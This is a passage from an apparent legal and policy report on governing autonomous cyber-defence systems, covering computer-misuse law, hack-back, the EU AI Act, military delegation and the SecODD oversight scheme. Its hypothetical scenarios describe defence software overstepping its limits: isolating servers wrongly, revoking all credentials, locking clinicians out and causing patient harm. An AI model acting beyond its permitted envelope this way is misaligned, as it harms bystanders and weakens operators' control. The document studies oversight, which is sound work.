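A civil organisation's system may act on a computer only if the organisation owns or controls it, or has the consent of whoever does. A soldier gets permission to isolate a server through the chain of command, but a manager at a hospital or company cannot authorise anything that the organisation itself has no right to do. A company that acts on other people's computers without consent usually commits a crime, although a state can sometimes do so under special powers such as Japan's, subject to the international law described earlier.

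### What counts as computer misuse

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Two offences in the text on govinfo, a US government site, matter most to defenders. The first is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The second is sending a program or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage includes making data or a system unavailable, so shutting down a stranger's server counts even if nothing breaks. The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including foreign ones whose use affects American commerce.

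Intentionally damaging a computer can bring up to ten years in prison if the damage costs victims at least $5,000 in a year or could disrupt someone's medical care. The maximum is life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death. The Act makes an exception for lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but not for victims who counterattack.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has similar offences. Section 1 covers unauthorised access to programs or data, and section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. Under section 17, an act is unauthorised unless the person doing it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide on such acts, or has consent from someone who is.

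Implied consent has limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails to overwhelm its server. The High Court held that the company's willingness to receive emails did not extend to these. A defender that flooded an attacker's server in return could not rely on implied consent either.

Both Acts apply to people and companies and require a guilty state of mind, which is harder to assess when software chooses the target. Suppose a company lets its system isolate only the company's own machines, but the inventory wrongly includes a supplier's server and the system shuts it down. Probably nobody has committed a crime, because nobody knew the act was unauthorised. If the supplier complains and the company doesn't correct the inventory, the next shutdown will be much harder to excuse. A company that sets its system to break into attackers' servers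 intends the intrusions from the start, even if it never learns which servers the system picks.

### Five actions at an online pharmacy

Suppose a security contractor runs an autonomous defence system for an online pharmacy with British and American customers, and for hundreds of other clients. The table applies the two Acts to five things the system might do.

| Action | Whose computer it changes | Position under the two Acts |
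|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an employee's laptop | The pharmacy's | Lawful |
| Suspend a customer's account | The pharmacy's | Lawful |
| Block a foreign provider's addresses | The pharmacy's | Lawful |
| Isolate machines at hundreds of clients | Each client's | Lawful where that client has consented |
| Delete stolen files from someone else's server | A stranger's | Criminal without the consent of whoever controls the server |

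**The laptop.** Because the pharmacy owns the laptop, its system can disconnect or even wipe it. If the employee works on their own phone, the pharmacy can refuse to connect it but needs consent to wipe it. In *Rajaee v. Design Tech Homes*, a 2014 Texas case, an employer had remotely wiped a departing worker's own iPhone. The worker's CFAA claim failed because the photos and contacts he lost were not the kind of financial loss the Act requires for a lawsuit, so the case is poor support for wiping phones without consent.

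A customer's account is a record on the pharmacy's own system, so suspending it is not computer misuse. But the customer may be entitled to notice under the pharmacy's terms, and EU data-protection law restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Losing a repeat prescription for insulin could count as a serious effect, though losing a discount does not. The pharmacy could let its system freeze new payments and changes of address while prescriptions already approved still go out.

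Blocking the addresses changes only the pharmacy's firewall, and neither Act gives a foreign provider a right to have its traffic accepted. But one address can serve many organisations, so the block may also cut off the courier that collects the pharmacy's parcels. The legal position changes if a block takes effect outside the network of whoever imposes it. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. Other providers adopted the route, and much of the internet could not reach YouTube for about two hours. A system that can alter internet routing needs much tighter limits on its actions than one that controls a firewall.

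The contractor's system acts on computers that belong to its clients, so its permission depends on their contracts. Suppose 240 of the contractor's 300 clients let it isolate any machine, 40 want a telephone call first, and 20 have excluded certain equipment, such as the pharmacy's dispensing robot. If the same suspicious program appears at all 300 within a minute, the contractor has no general permission to isolate the affected machines, so its software has to check the relevant client's terms before each action. A client also can't consent for equipment it doesn't control, and the robot may belong to a manufacturer that leases it out.

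The exact scope of consent can matter a great deal, as a dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike shows. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta used the company's software but said it had not agreed to automatic updates of this kind. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta's claim for computer trespass to proceed. A client that has excluded its robot could make a similar argument if the contractor isolated the robot anyway.

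Thieves have copied the pharmacy's prescription records to a server they rent from a hosting company abroad. The pharmacy's system finds the server's password in the thieves' malware and could use it to delete the records. But the pharmacy's rights in the records do not give it rights over the server. Logging in would be unauthorised access under both Acts, and deleting the files would probably be a second offence. The law of the country where the server is may also apply.

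Deleting the stolen copy might achieve little anyway, because the thieves have probably made another, and it could destroy evidence of who downloaded the records. The pharmacy would do better to telephone the hosting company, which can lawfully cut off the thieves' access because it is only suspending a customer's account.

### The American law on "defensive measures"

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 mainly to encourage companies to share information about threats. Its section on authorisations also explicitly permits a private entity to operate a "defensive measure" on its own system to protect its rights or property. The entity may do the same on another organisation's system with that organisation's written consent. This permission applies despite any other law.

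The 2020 edition of the United States Code on govinfo defines a defensive measure broadly, as any action, device, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Because the threat need only be suspected, a response to a false positive can still qualify. The definition excludes a measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system, or information on a system, belonging to someone who has not consented. Congress has since moved the definition to another section of the code, and the current text on govinfo refers to that section.

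Quarantining the laptop, suspending the account and blocking the addresses all fit this definition, but deleting the stolen files does not. Isolating clients' machines also fits if the contractor has written consent.

A booby-trapped file is a harder case. The pharmacy might hide among its records a file that erases itself when someone opens it elsewhere. The file would destroy only the pharmacy's own information, but it would do so on a thief's computer. The exclusion seems to depend on who owns the system rather than who owns the information, so the permission probably doesn't cover such a file. A file that only reports the address where someone opened it is easier to defend, as long as it gives the pharmacy no access to the computer there.

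The Act covers the computers that control industrial equipment, and it treats a city or state that supplies electricity, gas or water as a private entity. A city-owned power company can therefore rely on the Act, but a county hospital may not be able to, because that provision mentions only utility services. The hospital would still have an owner's ordinary right to defend its own computers.

The Act also gives less protection from lawsuits than its reputation suggests. Its section on liability, also on govinfo, bars claims for monitoring systems or sharing threat information, but does not mention operating a defensive measure. A company may therefore be allowed to isolate a machine but still face a claim for any resulting harm.

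### Is the 2015 Act in force?

The Act is in force in early December 2026, but only until Friday 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It originally expired on 30 September 2025. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes the short renewals that followed and the lack of a long-term solution. A spending bill that the House approved in September set the current expiry date, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

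Most of those involved want a longer renewal. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked for one until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). On 8 December the House introduced another temporary bill, which would fund the government until 19 March and also extend the Act. The Act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*).

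Another lapse would hurt detection more than quarantine, because companies would lose the Act's protection when they share threat data and would have to rely on older, narrower exceptions to wiretapping law when they monitor traffic. An autonomous system that depends on other companies' warnings might then receive fewer of them. A lapse would not make it illegal for the pharmacy to quarantine its own laptop, because the CFAA never prohibited that.

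### When a court supplies the permission

In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email program, to install web shells on thousands of servers. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder control a server remotely. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a magistrate in Houston then authorised the FBI to access the affected servers.

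The FBI sent its commands through the intruders' own web shells. According to Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers*, the FBI designed each command to make the server delete only the web shell. The Justice Department announced that agents had both copied and removed the web shells. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reported that the FBI had done this without telling the servers' owners or getting their consent.

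Technically, this was very close to what the pharmacy wanted to do, which was to enter a stranger's server through an opening the criminals had left and delete its stolen records. The FBI could do it lawfully because the judge's order replaced the owners' consent and the CFAA exempts authorised police work. Since 2016, federal rules have let one judge issue a warrant for hacked computers spread across five or more judicial districts.

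The warrant resembles a commander's advance permission in that the judge approved one kind of action against one kind of malware, rather than deciding separately on each of several hundred servers. Software could carry out such an order quickly, but obtaining it took longer. The Justice Department announced the removals about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws.

In the operation, the FBI did not repair the flaws or look for other malware, and the Justice Department warned owners that they might still need to expel the hackers from their networks. An owner who learned only that the FBI had cleaned the server could easily have thought it was safe.

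A company cannot apply for a criminal warrant, but it can ask a civil court for help. In June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of 23 internet domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were using. Microsoft planned to block the criminals and let everyone else's traffic through, but a technical error also cut off legitimate users. No-IP, which had no chance to object beforehand, said the outage affected 1.8 million customers. A judge can authorise such action, but in an urgent hearing may know no more than the applicant about who else it will harm.

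### Should victims be allowed to hack back?

In a hack-back, a private victim breaks into computers it believes are attacking it. Supporters argue that the police cannot pursue every case and that criminals face too little risk. Companies also have much of the necessary skill and, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), hold most of the world's online infrastructure.

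A well-known example supports both sides. In January 2010 the New York Times reported that Google had discovered intruders in its network and gained access to a computer in Taiwan that it suspected was a source of the attack. Its engineers found evidence of attacks on at least 33 other companies, which would surely have wanted to know, and signs that the attackers were in mainland China. If Google had automatically shut down the apparent source, it would have disabled a computer in the wrong place and lost the evidence.

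As with the hijacked hospital server, even a system that traces attacks accurately can hit a bystander. Suppose it identifies the attacking machine correctly 95% of the time, and attackers use hijacked machines in 60% of cases. The share of its counterattacks that reach a machine the attacker actually owns is then

0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, or 38%.

In an invented example, 124 of 200 counterattacks would hit a bystander's computer. Perfect tracing would lower that number only to 120, which shows why better tracing alone cannot solve the problem.

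Supporters can reply that the owner of a hijacked computer may be glad to have it cleaned, and that the law could restrict victims to mild actions. Representative Tom Graves proposed such a law, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, in 2017 and again in 2019, but Congress never passed it. The bill would have given victims a defence to criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed other people's information. The pharmacy might have been able to delete its own stolen records under such a law.

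The bill would not have protected victims from civil lawsuits or from prosecution abroad, where many of the computers would be. Private intrusions could also spoil a police investigation, or provoke a foreign government if the hackers worked for it. Hack-back is therefore easiest to justify when people look inside a suspect machine and pass the evidence to the police. Even that may expose private data, such as patients' records on a hijacked hospital server. Letting software destroy things automatically is much harder to justify, because most of the risk the company chooses to take falls on strangers.

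### The August 2026 programme

A US presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), created a programme in which approved American companies may spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf and under its supervision. The programme relies on the government's powers and leaves the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in place, so a company that hacks back on its own still breaks the law.

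Under the memorandum, the pharmacy's case would go through these steps:

1. The pharmacy gives its evidence to a participating company, possibly under a commercial contract.
2. That company proposes an operation to the government's National Coordination Center.
3. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, review the proposal.
4. If they approve, they give the company written permission and directions, and only then may it act.

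The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. They can require a participating company to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. A company that goes beyond its approved operation, for example by hitting a computer in the United States by mistake, must stop at once and report it. The memorandum's examples of such mistakes all concern Americans or American systems. Hitting a foreign hospital that was not an approved target should presumably trigger the same duty, but the memorandum doesn't mention such a case.

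Misattribution also remains a danger. The memorandum presumes that a foreign group is not part of a government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* points out that this lets companies target criminal groups that receive support from a state. The gang's government might mistake a company's attempt to disrupt the gang for an attack by the United States.

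The directors must approve every proposed operation in writing, so a counterattack within seconds is possible only if they approve a whole class of actions in one document. The memorandum doesn't clearly permit or forbid this. It requires the Center to automate parts of the programme where appropriate, but that could mean only speeding up the paperwork.

The programme's directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write operating procedures. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warned in August that the memorandum lacked details that would decide whether it worked. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in mid-October the government had still not settled how to pay or protect companies.

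### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for those who supply or use AI in the EU, and these depend largely on how risky the system's purpose is. It does not give anyone permission to act on a computer. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army's supplier sells the same cyber-defence agent to a hospital, the exclusion does not cover the hospital's use.

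The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which Article 14 requires suppliers to design so that people can oversee them effectively. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its decisions and stop it safely. Oversight should match the system's risks and autonomy. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop could be enough. But a stop button, like the US Army's kill switch, cannot help once an action has finished, so for fast actions the supplier would have to rely on limits set beforehand.

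Most civil cyber-defence tools are probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, which probably covers an agent that only defends a power grid against cyberattacks.

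The word "solely" leaves some doubt about what the exclusion covers. An agent that only blocks traffic and isolates office computers fits it well, but one that can also open circuit breakers or switch a pumping station to manual control does more than cybersecurity. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, safety components also include those whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe an agent that disconnects a grid's control room by mistake. The exclusion is in a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act but cannot override its articles. A hospital's tool might also be high-risk if it formed part of a medical device that needs outside safety approval, though ordinary network defence would not.

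The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. In 2026 the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's high-risk list, including those for critical infrastructure. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties, including human oversight, remain unchanged. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*. High-risk systems will also have to log events automatically from those dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028.

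In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. For cyber-defence, the delay also postpones an answer to what "solely" means. Until December 2027, a European power company can let such a tool act alone without meeting the Act's high-risk oversight duties, whichever reading of "solely" is right.

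## Which military practices of delegation suit civil networks

A power company or hospital has considerable legal freedom on its own network, so it has to decide what its software may do there without human approval. Armies have long made similar decisions about people, and five of their practices might suit civil networks. They give less freedom to act where an error would do more harm, name the person who holds the authority, and widen permission as a subordinate proves reliable. They also keep a way to stop and undo actions, and they record what happened. Each practice depends on conditions that a civil organisation may lack.

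### A substation that cannot wait

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a case that tests all five. An electricity substation contains protection relays, which detect a fault on a power line and open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second. Defence software monitoring the substation's network detects what look like malicious commands aimed at the relays. Within milliseconds it isolates parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside addresses and sets up decoys.

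Yazdinejad and colleagues say that an autonomous cyber-defence system has a "governance latency gap", meaning it must act faster than people can judge, authorise or account for the action. If isolation has to happen within 50 milliseconds and an operator needs five minutes to approve it, the operator is 6,000 times too slow. Better training will not close a gap of that size, so people have to make their decisions when they design the system and set its limits.

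The gap also disrupts rules that assume someone is present at the moment of action. For example, operators normally warn neighbouring companies before doing something that may affect them, but the software acts before anyone can do so.

The case is hypothetical, and Yazdinejad and colleagues call it stylised. They say that fully agentic defence is still largely conceptual, and that real substations would normally confine automatic responses to the data network. They cite no attack in which milliseconds affected the outcome. In the best-known attack on a power grid, in Ukraine in December 2015, the intruders had been inside the companies' networks for months before they opened breakers by remote control and cut off about 225,000 customers, so defenders had plenty of time to find them. But a malicious command can open a breaker almost as soon as it arrives, so the case is possible, even if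 rare.

The meaning of "isolation" also matters. Cutting the substation's data links leaves the electricity flowing and the relays working, but operators in the control room lose their readings and can no longer switch lines remotely. Disconnecting the substation electrically could black out a town.

### Four principles for acting at that speed

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four principles:

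1. The operator writes down an action envelope, which lists what the software may do, what equipment it must never alter, how long an action may last unless a person renews it, and what safe state it falls back to if something fails.
2. The software hands over to a person when an action passes set thresholds.
3. The software keeps records from which outsiders can reconstruct its decisions.
4. Operators on both sides of a border agree on standards, terms and ways to notify each other when an automatic action affects a neighbour.

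The second principle comes with a rule. The software must escalate to a person and restrict its own actions if

t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX.

Here t is presumably how long the software has been acting alone, and externality is the effect on other organisations. The remaining letters are limits that the operator sets. The software must escalate if any one test fails. For example, even with 99% confidence that an attack is under way, it has to escalate if its response would block an address that a neighbouring grid operator uses.

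This rule would interrupt the response in the substation case. Yazdinejad and colleagues list decoys both among the actions that software might take alone and among those that trigger escalation. Blocking outside addresses may trigger it too, so the software might have to refer two of its four responses to a person who cannot answer in time. However, the principles allow software that reaches a threshold to switch to a mode with fewer powers instead of waiting. It could isolate the affected part of the network at once and leave the decoys and outside addresses to an operator, since neither is likely to matter in the first 50 milliseconds.

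### Grading permission by the harm of an error

The US Army already requires more senior approval for higher risks in ordinary safety work. U.S. Army Garrison Fort Huachuca's *Policy 23-64, Commander’s Risk Management and Risk Decision Authority* (2023) allows a civilian director to accept low or medium risks and to delegate authority over low risks to a supervisor in writing. The garrison commander, a colonel, decides on high risks, and only a general may accept an extremely high one. The policy concerns accidents rather than software, but a command could grade an agent's actions on the same scale.

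Lohn and colleagues made a similar proposal for cyber-defence in 2023, suggesting that an agent's autonomy should depend on both the complexity of the action and the impact of an error. Complexity deserves its own rating because it affects how well anyone can predict an action's effects. The confidence threshold described earlier is based on the relative harm of a wrong action and a missed attack, so it is reliable only if somebody has estimated both harms correctly. The table applies the proposal to the substation, with illustrative ratings.

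| Action | Complexity | Impact of an error | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address that no partner uses | Low | Low | Act alone |
| Isolate one part of the data network | Low | Medium: operators lose readings | Act alone for a limited time |
| Reroute control traffic | High | Medium: commands may arrive late or not at all | Act alone only on routes that engineers have tested |
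| Change a relay's settings | High | Very high: damage, injury or a blackout | Ask a person |

Grading risk works in a command because one chain of superiors decides how much each kind of harm matters, but it can fail even there. In Fort Leonard Wood's *The Application of the U S Army RM Process is Broken*, Major Courtney Zimmerman argues that units do not manage risk effectively when they plan operations. Zimmerman attributes this to poor integration of risk management into planning, and perhaps to a lack of training, and wants one leader in each organisation to be responsible for the process. The ratings are also subjective, so two careful officers can grade the same danger differently.

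When a power company isolates a system by mistake, other people also bear much of the harm. Suppose a mistaken isolation would cost the company €20,000, and a real attack would cost it €180,000 in stolen data. Counting only its own losses, the company should isolate once it is 10% sure of an attack. But if the isolation would also cost customers €180,000 in lost power, a mistake would cost €200,000 in total, and the threshold would rise to 200/(200 + 180), or about 53%.

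A company protecting only its own office computers can do this grading alone. For a substation, someone representing customers and neighbouring operators, most obviously an energy regulator, also needs a say in the ratings. Lohn and colleagues found that companies rather than policymakers were deciding how much autonomy to allow, and that commercial secrecy made their reasons hard to examine. They wanted governments to set initial targets for how capable and trustworthy an agent must be before it may make decisions at a given level of risk. Those targets could change with the threat, as American military alert levels do.

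### Naming the person who holds the authority

*Commandership*, in Small Wars Journal, explains that a commander can delegate authority but not accountability. Naming someone on an order is therefore meaningful if that person controls what the order affects. Fort Huachuca's policy treats ownership of the resources needed to correct a hazard as an important factor in who may accept it. The policy also specifies who decides on high risks when the commander is away.

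Power companies usually divide control of autonomous defence software among three parties. The security manager understands the alerts, the control-room manager runs the substation but may be unable to judge an alert, and the vendor may be able to change the software's behaviour overnight with an update. Each can approve their own part without anyone having decided that the software may cut the substation's data links on the coldest night of the year.

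The company's board can use a written appointment in place of a military chain of command. It could give one manager authority over both security and operations for this purpose, or require the security and operations managers to sign together and name deputies for both. The contract should then forbid the vendor to widen the software's permissions without their signed approval. The Fort Huachuca test helps the board choose whom to appoint. That person should be able to send a crew to run the substation by hand when the data links go down.

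A hospital could pair its security manager with a senior clinician in the same way. A small clinic may have nobody who can judge the software's settings, and will probably accept the vendor's defaults. Its manager would then sign for the purchase without having assessed the risk. The clinic would do better to buy software that can do very little without human approval.

### Earning wider permission

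Ceder reports that US Army Cyber Command watches its agents at work before its governance board lets them do a task unsupervised. This method requires staff to supervise the agents and enough decisions to judge each agent by.

By a simple statistical rule, an agent that makes no mistakes in n supervised decisions has a true error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The decisions must be independent and typical of those it will make later. Suppose a large command's agent proposes 200 isolations a month. After six weeks it will have made about 300 proposals. If all of them were correct, the rule would put its error rate below about 1%.

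Suppose a power company's agent proposes only two isolations a month. After a year of perfect proposals, its error rate could still be as high as 12%. The company would need more than twelve years to collect as much evidence as the command collected in six weeks, and by then it would have replaced the software several times.

Companies that each have too few proposals to judge the software by can pool their records. If 150 substations ran the same version, together they would produce 300 proposals in a month. The vendor or an industry body could collect the results, although a record from one kind of substation may be of little use in predicting how the software will perform at another. A major update or retraining would also weaken the old evidence, as it does for an Army agent.

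Dotterrer and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which good rules require experience of using these agents, but organisations without good rules hesitate to use them. One way to start is to run an agent in shadow mode, where it proposes actions but cannot carry them out. People can then count how often it would have isolated a healthy network. If no real attack comes, they learn little about how the agent would handle one. Shadow mode also can't show what breaks when the agent actually cuts a link, so the company has to find that out in a drill, preferably during planned maintenance.

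### Stopping and undoing

A stop button is useful only if someone is there to press it. A military command can order an officer to stay on watch all night with authority to reverse the software's actions. Power companies generally staff their control rooms round the clock too, so they are better placed to adopt this practice than a small manufacturer whose office is empty at night.

In the substation case, the isolation takes 50 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to stop it. An operator can still undo it by reconnecting the data links, and Project Griffin's undo function would give the Army much the same ability. But this works only if an operator notices the isolation and is willing to reverse it.

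The time limit in the first principle of Yazdinejad and colleagues is a good substitute for the officer on watch. A site's isolation might lapse after 15 minutes unless a person renews it, so that an unstaffed site reconnects on its own after a false alarm. But a real intruder can also wait out the 15 minutes. A safer design would restore the connection in stages, first letting readings out to the control room while still blocking incoming commands.

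Lohn and colleagues also suggest slowing the network down or switching to manual operation during an attack so that people can keep up. Ukrainian crews restored power within hours in 2015 partly by going to substations and closing breakers by hand. A company can rely on manual operation only if it still employs people who know how to do it. Some hospital equipment may have no manual alternative, and the software should not isolate that equipment without a person's approval.

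### Recording every action

Griffin's software is supposed to open or update a service ticket for every action, according to the solicitation published by Intelligence Community News. In an army, a superior can order a subordinate to hand over these records and explain them. In a company, the vendor may hold half the records and regard them as trade secrets, or the company's lawyers may advise against showing them to anyone.

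Contracts or regulations therefore have to provide the access that rank provides in an army. Yazdinejad and colleagues want records that link each event to the data the software received, its assessment and the action it took. The records should also identify the version of the software and its rules, and be cryptographically protected from alteration. People outside the company need to be able to interpret the log too.

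The substation also needs accurate clocks. If the relay's clock runs 100 milliseconds ahead of the defence software's, the records may show the software isolating the network before the malicious command arrived. An investigator could then mistake a correct response for the cause of the trouble.

### SecODD

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, October 2026) turns most of these practices into a single scheme that an auditor could check. The three researchers work in South Korea, two of them at its National Security Research Institute. The name comes from the "operational design domain" of a self-driving car, the conditions in which the car may drive itself. These might include motorways in dry weather but not icy village streets.

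For cyber-defence, the equivalent is an envelope defined by the assets involved, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the permitted actions. In the paper's example, software may isolate a machine during normal supervised hours if the machine provides no live service and holds only public or ordinary internal data. It may not act alone during maintenance or a data migration, and it may never revoke a whole organisation's credentials on its own. The envelope can also widen temporarily. For example, the software might be allowed to isolate a machine that customers depend on if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check found the system in a trusted condition.

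The software is always in one of four control states.

| State | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose actions for a person to approve |
| Reversible automated | Take actions that it can roll back within a set time |
| High-impact automated | Take serious actions with permission given in advance and a compulsory review afterwards |
| Halt | Nothing beyond a minimal set of safe functions |

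Alarms, human overrides and failed updates can move an autonomous cyber-defence system from one state to another. Operators must have at least two independent ways to halt it.

SecODD also replaces the vague promise of human oversight with the probability that a qualified person overrides the software within a set time. A company can estimate this probability from records of how fast staff respond, whether the override channels work and who is on call. If staff managed an override within five minutes in 90 out of 100 surprise drills, the estimate would be about 0.9. The probability does not measure whether staff would recognise a mistake, which automation bias makes them less likely to do.

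Finally, the company has to meet seven conditions:

1. It has declared its envelope and a list of forbidden actions.
2. High-impact actions have advance approval and a timely human review.
3. Independent testers have attacked the software and observed it in shadow mode.
4. Nobody can alter the logs without leaving traces.
5. The company installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. Staff regularly rehearse overrides and rollbacks.
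7. The company reports incidents to an official registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang and colleagues call these conditions a "safe harbor", though meeting them brings no legal immunity. They are evidence that the company took care.

### Working out the score

After an incident, SecODD combines the three parts into a score:

L = a × (1 if the action was outside the envelope) + b × (1 − chance of intervention) + c × (1 if a condition failed)

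A lower score means that the company running the software has less to answer for. Kang and colleagues leave the weights a, b and c to policymakers. With illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a 0.9 chance of intervention, the scores are:

- inside the envelope, with every condition met: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03
- outside the envelope, with every condition met: 0.5 + 0.03 = 0.53
- outside the envelope, with a failed condition: 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.73

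The formula does not include the amount of harm. An action inside the envelope scores 0.03 even if it blacks out a town, and a harmless action outside it scores 0.53. This is defensible for a score meant to organise an investigation rather than set damages. But the company writes its own envelope, so it can lower a future score from 0.53 to 0.03 by declaring a wider one. An outsider therefore needs to judge whether the envelope is reasonable. The independent tests in the third condition do not do this, because they take place within whatever envelope the company has declared.

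The substation's score also depends on what counts as intervention. If it means stopping the isolation before it happens, the probability of intervention is zero, and even a permitted isolation scores 0.30. If it means reversing the isolation within ten minutes, the probability might be 0.9 and the score 0.03. The second definition makes more sense for an action that is easy to undo, but the company should have to state which one it used.

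### A false ransomware alarm

Kang and colleagues apply SecODD to an invented false alarm. Staff are moving a large amount of data with approval when software detects mass renaming of files on an important server and mistakes it for ransomware, which typically renames files in this way. The software isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes a service account, which programs use to log in to other systems. Customers lose a service as a result.

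The action counts as outside the envelope because the company had not included the migration in the envelope's timetable. The logs, the speed of human override and the rollback all pass. With the weights and chance of intervention used above, the score is 0.53.

Kang and colleagues put most of the blame on the company for not giving the software its schedule of planned changes. They recommend that the software return to the advisory state whenever that schedule is missing, and that it find two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything. The second remedy works only if the signs are independent, and renamed files and heavy disk activity may not be, because a migration can produce both.

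The paper is inconsistent about how serious these actions are. Its definitions give freezing a service account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action, but the scenario places the whole response in the reversible tier. High-impact actions of this kind need approval from two people, which the scenario doesn't mention. If the freeze belonged in the higher tier, the check on human control would fail, which would probably also count as a failed condition and raise the score to at least 0.73.

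In the paper's other scenario, a clock error after maintenance causes many valid login codes to fail. The software classifies this as an attack and revokes everyone's credentials. This fails the envelope check and also the human-control check, because people learn of it only afterwards. Kang and colleagues would remove the software's power to revoke credentials and have it slow logins or ask users for extra proof of identity instead.

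Kang and colleagues got these audit results by applying their rules to invented scenarios, not by measuring a working security centre. The results show that the scheme can separate different kinds of failure, but not that companies using it would have fewer failures.

### Is civil practice the better teacher?

Much of the military practice described here came from civilian industry. The Army planned its defences in exercises with companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, according to Axios. DefenseScoop reports that Griffin will act through products such as Microsoft's Defender. Companies' IT departments used service tickets long before Griffin. AFCEA reported that the Army sought Griffin through a procedure for buying commercial solutions. Colonel David Bergmann, who manages the Army's cyber warfare projects, said in a statement quoted by Harper that the private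 sector "drives rapid innovation" in this field. SecODD borrows from the rules for self-driving cars.

Substation relays are a closer precedent for autonomous defence software than a lieutenant acting on delegated authority. Power companies have let these relays open breakers without human approval for generations. Engineers calculate the settings in advance, coordinate them with those on neighbouring lines and test the equipment. The relays then act in milliseconds, with permission given in advance.

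On 14 August 2003 a relay on the power grid in Ohio responded to an overloaded line as if it had a fault and disconnected it, which helped to set off a cascade that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress then provided for mandatory reliability standards, and regulators later approved rules on relay settings. Civil industry can therefore learn from its mistakes without a chain of command, if a regulator can require every company to apply the lesson.

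The Army, by contrast, has run its agents on a live network for less than a year. Dotterrer and colleagues, who work for the Army, wrote in 2026 that no organisation had specifically addressed the new problems of governing autonomous AI in cyber operations. An organisation that buys commercial tools still has to decide who may switch them on, and the military habit of naming one person in writing is useful here. A power company should start with its own relay engineers when setting limits on what the software may do in a substation.

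## Who answers for harm done by a civil system

Careful engineering limits will not prevent every mistake, and someone has to pay for the resulting harm. When an army's software injures someone, the state usually takes responsibility for the actions of everyone in the chain of command. A civil system may involve several companies, each with its own contracts and lawyers, and the injured person has to show which of them should pay.

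### A hospital lockout

Suppose a German hospital installs an autonomous cyber-defence system in January 2027. The hospital owns the network and approves what the system may do. A contractor runs the system from its own security centre. The vendor built the system and sells it under its own brand, and a separate developer supplies the language model inside it.

One evening in March, a coach crash brings 30 casualties to the emergency department. Staff open hundreds of patient records within minutes, many of them from shared computers. At 21:14 the system wrongly flags this as data theft and revokes the accounts of 60 clinicians, along with the emergency account that staff use when ordinary logins fail.

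At 21:25 a doctor treats an unconscious patient for an open fracture. The doctor can't open the patient's record, which lists a severe penicillin allergy, and gives a penicillin antibiotic. The patient goes into shock and suffers brain damage. The contractor's analyst restores the accounts at 21:54, 40 minutes after the lockout began.

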